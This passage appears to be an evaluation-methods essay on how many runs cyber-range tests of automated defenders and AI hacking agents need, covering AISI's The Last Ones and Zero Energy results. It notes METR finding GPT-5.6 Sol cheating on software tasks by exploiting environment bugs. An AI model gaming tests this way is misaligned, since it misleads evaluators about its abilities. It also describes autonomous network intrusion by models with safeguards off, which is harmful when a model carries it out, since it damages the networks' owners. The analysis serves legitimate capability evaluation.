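Memory may also have shaped the answers. The interviewees were recalling events from nine months earlier and knew how their teams had finished, which may have led members of the winning team to remember being very prepared. Members of the same team sometimes disagreed about basic facts. For example, one member of team P put the share of newcomers at 30%, and another at 50%. The thesis is more convincing as an account of what four teams did and why than as evidence of how much each choice helped.

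### Replacing the red team with a program

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did without human attackers so that they could repeat their trials. They tested automated defenders on Crate, a range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency has used for exercises since 2008. Their network had 37 virtual machines, including a payroll server, a mail server and 16 office computers. The other tests they found on working networks had used fewer than ten machines.

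Most earlier work scored automated defenders only in simulators, which represent a network by rules and states without running its software. In one example, the CAGE Challenge simulations, the attacker can never be fully expelled and keeps acting until the episode ends. Simulation is fast enough for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Nyberg and colleagues also trained their defenders in a simulator, for two million steps, which would have taken almost two years at the range's pace of one step every 30 seconds.

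The experiment compared four defenders on the range, none of them a language model. One did nothing. Another followed a fixed rule, shutting down or isolating any machine with a suspicious alert. The other two used reinforcement learning, and one of these was trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts to prepare it for imperfect data.

The attacker was Lore, a program that picks actions from a menu using machine-learning models and rules of thumb. Unlike a human red team, it does not adjust its approach after a bad run. Its log records which actions succeeded, so scoring does not depend on anyone's memory or judgement. Each run lasted two hours, roughly the time Lore needed to reach its goals on an undefended network. Before each run, the range restored every machine from a saved copy and let the system settle for half an hour.

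Lore's choices still vary, so the damage varies even when the defender does nothing. In those runs, the standard deviation of the damage in each set of conditions was between 4% and 8% of the average. Exercises with human red teams rarely include such a baseline, because organisers would have to let the team attack an undefended network several times.

### Randomising conditions between runs

The team completed 134 runs, about 30 per defender. Before each run, its software chose three conditions at random:

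- whether simulated office workers were sending mail, opening files and using remote desktops;
- whether Lore used its Guided setting, which keeps to the fastest route to the payroll server, or its Exploratory setting, which picks targets more randomly and has more actions available;
- which of three minor machines to remove from the network.

The software also drew the defender at random from those that had not yet had a turn. This protects the comparison between defenders from slow changes in the range. If one defender had all its runs in the first week and another in the second, a fault that appeared in the second week would look like a difference between them. Random order spreads the fault across both, so it adds noise but does not favour either one.

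Varying several conditions at once also uses the runs efficiently, because every run with office workers adds to the estimate of their effect, whichever attacker it used. However, each exact combination gets few runs. Four defenders, two attackers and two user settings make 16 combinations with about eight runs each, and counting the changes to the network leaves even fewer runs per combination.

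Nyberg and colleagues used analysis of variance to test how much of the variation in scores was associated with each condition. The attacker's setting mattered most for every defender. The office workers mattered in most cases, and removing three machines made no significant difference. The removal was a weak test of whether the defenders can cope with a new network, because all three machines were off the Guided attacker's route and the other 34 stayed in place.

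Randomisation could not protect against a fault that affected every defender. In a number of early runs, Lore was barely working, and the researchers thought the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the problem only when they added the do-nothing defender, which did very well even though it took no action. After that, they began each day with a calibration run in which Lore attacked unopposed. Throughout the study, the machine where Lore started also lacked monitoring software, so no defender could see or remove the attacker there.

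### What the scores say about the defenders

The score is a penalty that accumulates at every step. Each machine is rated from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The penalty per step is confidentiality plus integrity for a machine that Lore controls, availability for a machine the defender has shut down, and half of availability for a machine the defender has isolated. The payroll server is rated 2, 5 and 5, so over an hour (120 steps) it adds 840 points if Lore controls it, 600 if the defender has shut it down, and 300 if the defender has isolated it.

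The table gives each defender's average score, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, and the standard deviation. Five people with experience of analysing logs also did the task, once each.

| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 11,020 ± 826 | 10,875 ± 546 | 2,904 ± 133 | 2,883 ± 117 |
| Fixed rule | 11,586 ± 1,737 | 12,157 ± 1,467 | 4,721 ± 514 | 9,525 ± 929 |
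| Learned | 12,422 ± 955 | 14,270 ± 1,181 | 6,307 ± 1,332 | 13,205 ± 1,569 |
| Learned with noise | 7,779 ± 5,723 | 8,597 ± 4,745 | 3,214 ± 429 | 5,812 ± 694 |
| People | not tested | 2,875 ± 365 | not tested | 2,956 ± 564 |

The defender trained with noise had the best overall average of the four programs and clearly beat the fixed rule. Its advantage over doing nothing is much less certain. If all four conditions count equally, its average cost was 6,351, against 6,921 for doing nothing. It did better than doing nothing against the Exploratory attacker but worse against the Guided one. Based on these averages, doing nothing would have had the lower cost if more than about 63% of the runs had used the Guided attacker. An organisation would need to know which kind of attacker it faces before it could use the overall ranking.

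Costs also varied widely between runs. Against the Exploratory attacker without users, the noise-trained defender's cost averaged 7,779, with a standard deviation of 5,723. Some runs had high costs because the defender let Lore into the office computers. With about eight runs, the standard error is around 2,000. Using the multiplier of 2.36 for so few runs, instead of 1.96, the 95% interval for the average is roughly 3,000 to 12,600, which includes the cost of doing nothing.

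False alarms caused much of the programs' difficulty. Against the Guided attacker, adding office workers raised the noise-trained defender's cost by about 80% and roughly doubled the cost of the other two active defenders. People were much better at ignoring false alarms. Against the Exploratory attacker, their costs averaged less than 3,000, while every program averaged more than 7,700. Against the Guided attacker, however, they did no better than the program that did nothing. Only two people faced the Exploratory attacker and three faced the Guided one, so these results are rough indications of human performance.

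### An attacker that does not think

A human attacker who noticed that machines went offline soon after every noisy scan could exploit the pattern, perhaps by setting off alerts across the office network so that the defender shut down much of the company. Lore had a similar effect without planning it. In its Exploratory setting, it scanned office computers that it could not capture, and the defenders caused disruption by reacting to the alerts. Nyberg and colleagues warn that automated defenders may give attackers new openings, but trials with an attacker that does not look for such openings cannot show how serious they are.

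The defenders also had an advantage that they would not have against an unfamiliar attacker. To translate the monitoring system's alerts into possible attack steps, the researchers collected a week of alerts from Lore and the simulated users and sorted them by hand. They acknowledge that this introduced some bias. An attacker using other methods might cause alerts that the translation leaves out, and the defender would not see them. More runs against Lore would not show how well the defenders would perform against a different attacker.

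Automated attackers can still be useful for exercises and tests. Tammsoo cites work by Holm and Sommestad suggesting that automated attacks can be about as realistic and balanced as attacks planned by people. Researchers could automate most runs on a range and have a skilled person attack the same defenders in a smaller number. If the defenders ranked differently against the person, the researchers would know that the automated results depended on Lore's limitations.

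## The Last Ones, one scenario with ten runs per model

In The Last Ones, a language model attacks and nobody defends. UK AISI built the range because much of the difficulty of a real attack lies in chaining dozens of steps together across many machines, and puzzles that test one skill at a time leave that out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, calls the range a first step towards measuring that ability. Most results since then use ten runs per model, which is enough to show large differences between models but too few to settle many of the smaller ones.

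### A small network with a planted route

The simulated company has four subnets (separate sections of its network) and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the first break-in. To take the protected data, the agent has to explore the network, exploit vulnerable services, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

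The designers of The Last Ones planted a route to compromise, so an agent that gets stuck has missed an available way forward. The planted route also makes scoring simpler, because the designers know all the steps in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts The Last Ones with a newer, harder range that has no planted route.

The Last Ones also lacks active defenders and defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent can run a noisy scan that might get an intruder removed from a monitored company network. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks where the attacker already has access.

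AISI reports the success rate and the milestone score, which here runs from 0 to 32. It also groups the steps into nine stages, shown as labelled lines on its charts. During a run, the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

### Results from April to July 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, finishing it in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

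In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

The July results included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Later that month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it completed the scenario in one of ten runs and averaged 17 steps. They also reported that the strongest models from earlier tests, which they did not name, completed it in 6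 and 7 of ten runs, and that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Runs completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | chart only |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | chart only |
| July | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
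| July | Strongest US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The US models in the joint test ran with their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. A member of the public using them with safeguards on might therefore get much less help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

### What the shaded bands mean

Not every model in AISI's April chart had ten full runs. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs up to 10 million and five up to 100 million. The two oldest models each had ten runs, all of which stopped at 10 million. AISI uses a dashed line to mark where the number of runs drops.

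Where a curve switches from averaging 15 runs to averaging five, it can move just because ten runs have dropped out. If the five remaining runs had started well by luck, the curve would jump at 10 million tokens even if the model had made no further progress.

The shaded band around each average in the chart extends from the worst run to the best, though many readers will take it for a confidence interval. Adding runs can widen this band but never narrow it, because a new run may score above the previous best or below the previous worst. By contrast, adding runs tends to narrow a confidence interval. The table gives typical widths, in standard deviations, for scores that follow a bell curve.

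| Runs | Worst to best run | 95% confidence interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

A model with five runs can have a narrower band than a model with 15, even though its average is much less certain. Overlap between bands is also a poor guide to whether two averages differ. With ten runs each, two models' bands can overlap heavily even when their averages are clearly different.

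### Testing the gaps between models

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. Given the total number of successes, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly between the two models. This probability is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 is significant at the usual 5% level.

One checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the scenario in three of its ten runs and the other in six, for a total of nine successes in 20 runs. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the first checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so p is 0.37. If the two checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap at least this big would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

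| Completions out of ten | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 against 3 | 0.21 |
| 3 against 6 | 0.37 |
| 1 against 6 | 0.06 |
| 1 against 7 | 0.02 |
| 6 against 7 | 1.00 |

The first row compares Opus 4.6 with the April version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed the range first, but the completions alone do not rule out that the two models had the same success rate and Mythos Preview was luckier. A model would need at least five completions to differ significantly from one with none, and at least nine to differ from one with three.

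A high p-value does not show that two models are equally good. AISI concluded that the newer checkpoint was stronger, and that checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower supports this. But an increase from three to six in ten runs is weak evidence by itself and is not enough to establish a trend.

UK AISI / CAISI describe Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" the leading US models on the range, but give no interval or test. The completion counts support "significantly" against the model with seven completions, where p is below the usual threshold, but not quite against the model with six, where p is just above it. Choosing the best of several rivals also makes the gap look more convincing than it is, because the best result is more likely to have benefited from luck. Combining the two rivals gives 13 completions in 20 runs against Kimi K3's 1 in 10, with p of about 0.007. This is stronger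 evidence, but it assumes that both rivals have the same success rate.

Other evidence makes the conclusion fairly safe. The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known vulnerabilities in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

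### How many runs a comparison needs

Before testing, an evaluator can calculate how many runs would probably reveal a difference of a given size. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For two true success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the standard approximation for the number of runs per model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

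The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 30% and 60%, p̄ is 0.45. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.704 = 1.38 and the second is 0.84 × 0.671 = 0.56. The square of their sum is about 3.78, and dividing by 0.3² = 0.09 gives 42 runs per model. Fisher's test is a little stricter than this approximation assumes, so an evaluator planning to use it would need about 49 runs per model.

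With only ten runs per model, Fisher's test would detect a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60% about 12% of the time. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 runs per model, so the results of 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 in the joint assessment are not enough to rank those two models.

More runs are sometimes affordable. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 each, 42 runs cost $3,570, which seems cheap for a result that might affect how a government responds to a new model. The 356 runs would cost about $30,000 per model, which is harder to justify for a ten-point difference.

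In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described its samples as large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

### Counting steps instead of completions

Under full completion, a run that stops at step 31 and a run that stops at step 3 both count as failures. The milestone score records the difference, so it can take fewer runs to tell models apart, and the score can also distinguish between models that never finish.

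Comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 shows the advantage of average milestone scores over completion counts. Kimi K3 completed the scenario once in ten runs and GLM-5.2 never did, a difference with a p-value of 1. If their true success rates were 10% and 0%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 74 runs per model. But their average milestone scores were 17 and 11, a gap of six steps. Detecting a gap between averages with the same power takes roughly 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² runs per model.

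AISI's published results do not include standard deviations, but the averages set a lower limit for some of them. If Kimi K3's completed run counts as 32 steps, its other nine runs averaged 15.3, and the standard deviation must be at least 5.3. Thirteen runs each would be enough if both models had a standard deviation of 5.3, but it would take 28 if the standard deviation were 8.

Comparing average steps instead of success rates may not reduce the number of runs needed when complete runs account for most of the gap between two models. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April included three complete runs, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. The standard deviation of Mythos Preview's step counts was at least 6.9. If Opus 4.6's runs varied as much, distinguishing the two models by steps would take about 21 runs each, while distinguishing success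 rates of 30% and 0% would take about 22 each.

Each model's sample is ten runs, not 320 separate observations, because most of the 32 steps in a run depend on earlier ones. A run that fails at step 12, for example, usually never attempts step 20. Treating all the steps as independent would give a p-value of about two in a million for Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2, which would greatly overstate the evidence for a difference.

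Averaging steps also assumes that each step represents a similar amount of progress. If step 12 requires difficult reverse engineering and the next five steps are routine once the agent has the result, a model that gets past step 12 gains six steps for one extra skill. A model stuck at step 12 gets no credit for the five routine steps, even if it could do them easily.

The published results allow a rough check of whether the steps are equally hard. If an agent completes each step with the same probability s, and its run ends at the first failure, it finishes the range with probability s³² and completes s(1 − s³²)/(1 − s) steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and the April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, which would correspond to finishing 22%, 25% and 46% of their runs. They actually finished 0%, 10% and 30%. With so few runs, these shortfalls are only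 weak evidence that the later steps are harder or that agents run out of tokens before they reach them.

The two scores can rank models differently. A model that always stopped at step 24 would average 24 steps, while one that finished half its runs and stopped at step 8 in the rest would average 20. A researcher studying how agents get stuck may prefer to score models by average steps. For a company worried about losing its database, the second model is more dangerous.

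### How token budgets change the result

No model that AISI had tested by July 2026 could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. With a limit of 10 million, every model in the table above would have completed none of its ten runs, although their milestone scores would have differed.

An evaluator with 100 million tokens therefore cannot freely trade run length for more runs. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would all fail. One run of 100 million might succeed, but it would give little evidence of how often that happens. On this range, the evaluator has to make the runs long first and then repeat them.

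In AISI's shorter hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from the research organisation METR, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would take. It follows a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task 20 times as long needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. Agents need millions of tokens for hour-long tasks, so a 20-hour range should need tens of millions, which is about what AISI found. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging risk.

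On the shorter tasks, AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Later improvements therefore take far more tokens. If the pattern continued, getting from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per run, though it cannot continue indefinitely because no success rate exceeds 100%.

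Tight token budgets also distort comparisons between old and new models. AISI compares models by their time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. The trend across models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI therefore recommends reporting scores as a curve across budgets, which shows whether they were still rising at the largest budget tested.

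With few runs, it is harder to tell whether a model's score is still rising as it uses more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined five models on The Last Ones and found three still improving at 100 million tokens. It counts a model as flat if its average score, growing at the rate seen over the last doubling of tokens, would rise by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Five runs of 32 steps contain 160 steps, so one extra step in one run between 50 and 100 million tokens raises the average by 0.6 points, or about two points per tenfold increase. A single step is therefore enough to classify a model as still improving.

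The two flat curves probably have opposite explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, seems to have reached the limit of its abilities early, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale. In April, AISI had expected the earlier checkpoint to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Both findings may be right, since they concern different checkpoints, but the newer checkpoint's flat curve is based on only five runs.

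Even a truly flat curve does not show why an agent stopped making progress. AISI points out that the agent may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or be unable to carry out a long plan coherently. Hints like those Ghanem's colleagues gave could help distinguish the two. An agent that lacks only one skill should continue easily after a hint, while one with a broader problem would soon get stuck again.

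### What a single event would have reported

Suppose an organiser had run a model with a true success rate of 10% against this network once, in front of an audience. There is a 90% chance that the attack would have failed and the headline would have been that AI cannot take over a company network, which is wrong. If the attack had succeeded, the headline would have been that AI can do it with no human help. That is true, but an audience could easily take it to mean that the attack usually works.

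Ten runs would help, but they can still miss a capability that a model has. A model with a 10% success rate fails all ten about 35% of the time, so Kimi K3, which completed the scenario once, could easily have completed it zero times. At that rate, an evaluator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

For most of its tests, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* discounts lucky successes by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solve it. It did not apply this rule to The Last Ones. A model with a 10% success rate would meet the rule only 8% of the time. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to rely on the model, but it is less suitable for judging danger, because an attacker can try again or move on to another target. At $85 a run, a 10% success rate means an average cost of $850 per success, which would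 be trivial for a criminal group. However, active defenders on a real network might well remove the agent long before step 32.

A single event would also be a poor way to compare two models. If one model succeeds 10% of the time and another 70%, and each gets one attempt, the better model wins in 63% of events. The two tie in another 34%, usually because both fail, and the weaker model wins in 3%. An observer could still learn from a tie by noting where each agent got stuck and what it tried next.

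## Zero Energy, repeated success and a flaw shared by every run

Most models failed most of their runs on The Last Ones, and ten runs per model were often too few to tell the models apart. Two models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, so their success is less likely to be due to chance. But a fault in the range's setup was present in every run, and more runs could not have corrected for it.

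### A company network built to resist attack

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

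The network has no planted route. Its designers used threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack and how, and tried to close the routes they could foresee. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose is to test whether a model can find a way through such a network by itself. Zorz (2026) lists some of the protections in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*: the corporate, management and research parts of the network have separate administration, administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

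The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no login credentials and no internet. It is told to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems and gets no further guidance.

AISI tested three models from OpenAI. The intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals, as before.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
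| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 71.5% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | see below | none | none |

For a perfect record of n runs, the lower limit is the success rate p at which pⁿ = 0.025. For 12 runs, this is 0.735. A model that fails about one attempt in four could therefore produce this record, but only 2.5% of the time.

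AISI also observed agent behavior that a count of successes would not have shown. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### Why test a model that fails

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls it the control model. Strictly, a control should differ from the thing under test in only one respect, and Sol differs from the Astra models in many, so it is more of a reference point. Its failures still make it less likely that the Astra models succeeded because the range was easy or because a trivial mistake gave the answer away.

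Very few failures are enough for this purpose. If Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, there would be C(14, 2) = 91 ways to distribute the two failures among the 14 runs by Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Only one of them puts both failures on Sol, so Fisher's test would give p = 1/91, or 0.011. Putting a tight limit on Sol's own success rate takes more attempts. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 70.8%, and 12 failures in 12 attempts with a rate as high as 26.5%.

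The failures also don't show that Sol lacks the ability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### The run that an infrastructure fault stopped

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. An evaluator can treat such a run in several ways.

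| Treatment of the interrupted run | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 11 of 11 | 71.5% to 100% |
| Count it as a failure | 11 of 12 | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| Count it as a success | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% |

Leaving the run out seems right here, as long as the server fault was no more likely to hit a run that was going badly than one that was going well. Counting the run as a success would assume what the test was meant to find out, and counting it as a failure would attribute a server fault to the model, although that gives a useful worst case.

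That condition is less likely to hold than it seems, because longer runs are more likely to hit a fault. On a range that breaks down once in 500 hours on average, a 15-hour run has a 3% chance of being interrupted and a 100-hour run has an 18% chance. Agents that are stuck tend to keep going until their budget runs out, so dropping interrupted runs would remove a larger share of failures than of successes and raise the success rate. The effect is probably small for the Astra models, which had one interruption in 24 runs, but it might be large on an unreliable range.

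Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They usually keep the partial information, which here would be that the agent had not reached the goal by the time the run stopped. The run then counts towards estimates of how many attempts succeed within 10 or 20 hours, if it lasted that long, but not towards estimates for times after it stopped.

Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should write it down before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to look for a technical excuse after a surprising failure but not after a surprising success. METR (2026) faced a harder version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol's detected cheating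 rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. Evaluators can count such runs as successes, count them as failures or exclude them, and if there are enough of these runs, that choice can affect the result more than the model's skill does.

### A foothold that nobody intended

Zero Energy's environment also had a bug. The agents should have started outside the company's defences and broken into its outward-facing machines before reaching anything internal. A misconfigured router in the range gave them access to protected internal services from the start. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

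Under METR's definition, using this opening might count as cheating. That seems too harsh for a range with no planted route, where every way in is something the designers overlooked, and real companies misconfigure routers too. The runs are still flawed because they tested something other than what AISI had set out to test.

An attack from outside has a chance *a* of gaining a foothold and, from there, a chance *b* of reaching the goal. AISI meant to measure *a* × *b*, but the runs measured something close to *b*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, *b* is at least 73.5% at the stated confidence level, but the runs provide almost no evidence about *a*. The whole attack would succeed at least 66% of the time if *a* is 90%, but at most 10% of the time if *a* is 10%. A thousand successes in a thousand runs would raise the lower limit for *b* to 99.6% but leave *a* as uncertain as before. The times and costs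 also leave out the first stage.

The fault affected every run because they all used the same design. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs must have overlapped. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours, and 12 runs with a median of 15.4 hours and a minimum of 5.3 hours take at least 134 hours in total. Testers who need several copies of a range for overlapping runs normally make them from one template, so any mistake in the template appears in every copy.

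A fault shared by every run tends to be harder to notice than a random one because it does not make results scatter, and 12 identical outcomes can look reassuring. Nyberg's team discovered that their attacker was broken only when a defender that did nothing scored suspiciously well. Sol's failure on Zero Energy gave no such warning, because a model is expected to fail on a hard range. Catching a shared fault requires reading the transcripts, or checking before the first run that the agent's machine cannot reach anything it is not supposed to reach.

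In an exercise, the white cell has a good chance of noticing such a fault during play. If a red team appeared inside a network an hour too early, the defenders would probably open a ticket, and the staff could close the gap by lunchtime. The training would still be useful, but the morning and the afternoon would then be different tests. Attackers who had already used the gap would keep their gains, while those who had not found it would lose the chance. The final score would mix the two conditions in proportions that nobody could work out afterwards.

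Evaluators of AI agents can instead stop, repair the range and start again from the first run. At $168 a run, this costs far less than recalling 16 national teams. Evaluators should not repair the range partway through and pool the results, because six successes before the repair and six after are two separate samples, each compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

AISI kept its runs and disclosed the agents' actual starting position. This is a fair way to keep the data usable, although the position is slightly odd. A real intruder with a foothold often controls a machine inside the network or has an employee's login, while these agents had only a connection. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to measure the two stages separately in the range's next version, where some runs will begin outside the company's defences and others from a foothold. If a model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs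 from inside and 4 of 12 from outside, the difference would be a measure of how much the outer defences reduced its success rate.

### When every run succeeds

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, so this measure does not distinguish them (a ceiling effect). They may still differ in reliability. A model with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 12 runs 54% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would do so 28% of the time.

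Additional runs narrow the interval slowly. Raising its lower limit to 95% would take 72 successes without a failure and cost about $12,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Raising it to 99% would take 368 successes without a failure and cost about $62,000. This precision is hardly worth the money for judging danger, because an attacker who succeeds nine times in ten is about as worrying as one who never fails.

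The models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much, but medians from 11 and 12 runs are also uncertain. An exact interval for a median can be calculated from the sorted times alone. With 12 independent runs, the range from the third-fastest to the third-slowest contains the true median about 96% of the time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's range ended well below the start of GPT-6 Astra's, the ranking would be secure.

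Running time and cost also depend on things other than skill. A run takes longer if the company's servers are busy, and a price cut makes a model cheaper without making it better at hacking. Server load and price affect the number of tokens less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 73.1 million tokens, which would have been within the 100-million-token limit AISI used on The Last Ones.

Another remedy is to count successes within a time or cost limit. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had finished by 15.4 hours. At most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs had finished by then, because its median was 42.6 hours. A plot of the share of runs that succeed within each number of hours or dollars would show both models below 100% for part of the curve, and Sol would appear on the same chart as a flat line at zero. AISI already recommends curves across token budgets, and such curves are close to essential for models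 that always succeed in the end.

The fastest run is a poor basis for ranking models. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the figure made headlines. The minimum of a sample can fall but never rise as the sample grows, so a model with 50 runs has an unfair advantage over a model with five. An attacker would also have to pay for the slower runs. Starting 12 copies at once and stopping them all when the first one succeeded would cost roughly $600. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI's staff had spent on the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

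A harder test would restore the differences between models, at least for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how grading tasks by difficulty can help. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any task in the top "Elite" grade, so that grade was too hard to distinguish them. The grades are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, but the set still leaves much more room to measure improvement than a single range with one final goal.

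Such ranges can also go out of date quickly. Zero Energy took five months of work to produce, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

### What else the runs had in common

The router was one of several conditions that stayed the same in every run, and each may have moved the success rate away from what the same model would achieve against a real company. The table shows the direction of each effect, based on judgement rather than measurement.

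| Condition | Probable effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Raises it, compared with public use |
| No people or AI systems responding to the attack | Raises it |
| One set of Windows protections switched off | Raises it |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Raises it |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
| No internet access for the agent | Lowers it |
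| No human steering the agent | Lowers it |

The lack of human defenders probably matters most. Automated security software ran on the machines, but nobody was there to investigate alerts or disconnect an intruder during a typical 15-hour run. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could stay undetected. The Windows protections were off because they work poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The small network could have made the task harder, because it offered fewer ways in, or easier, because it was simpler to explore.

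AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve it. This is a reasonable claim about what the models can do, but it doesn't apply to their success rate against real companies, which could well be lower than on the range.

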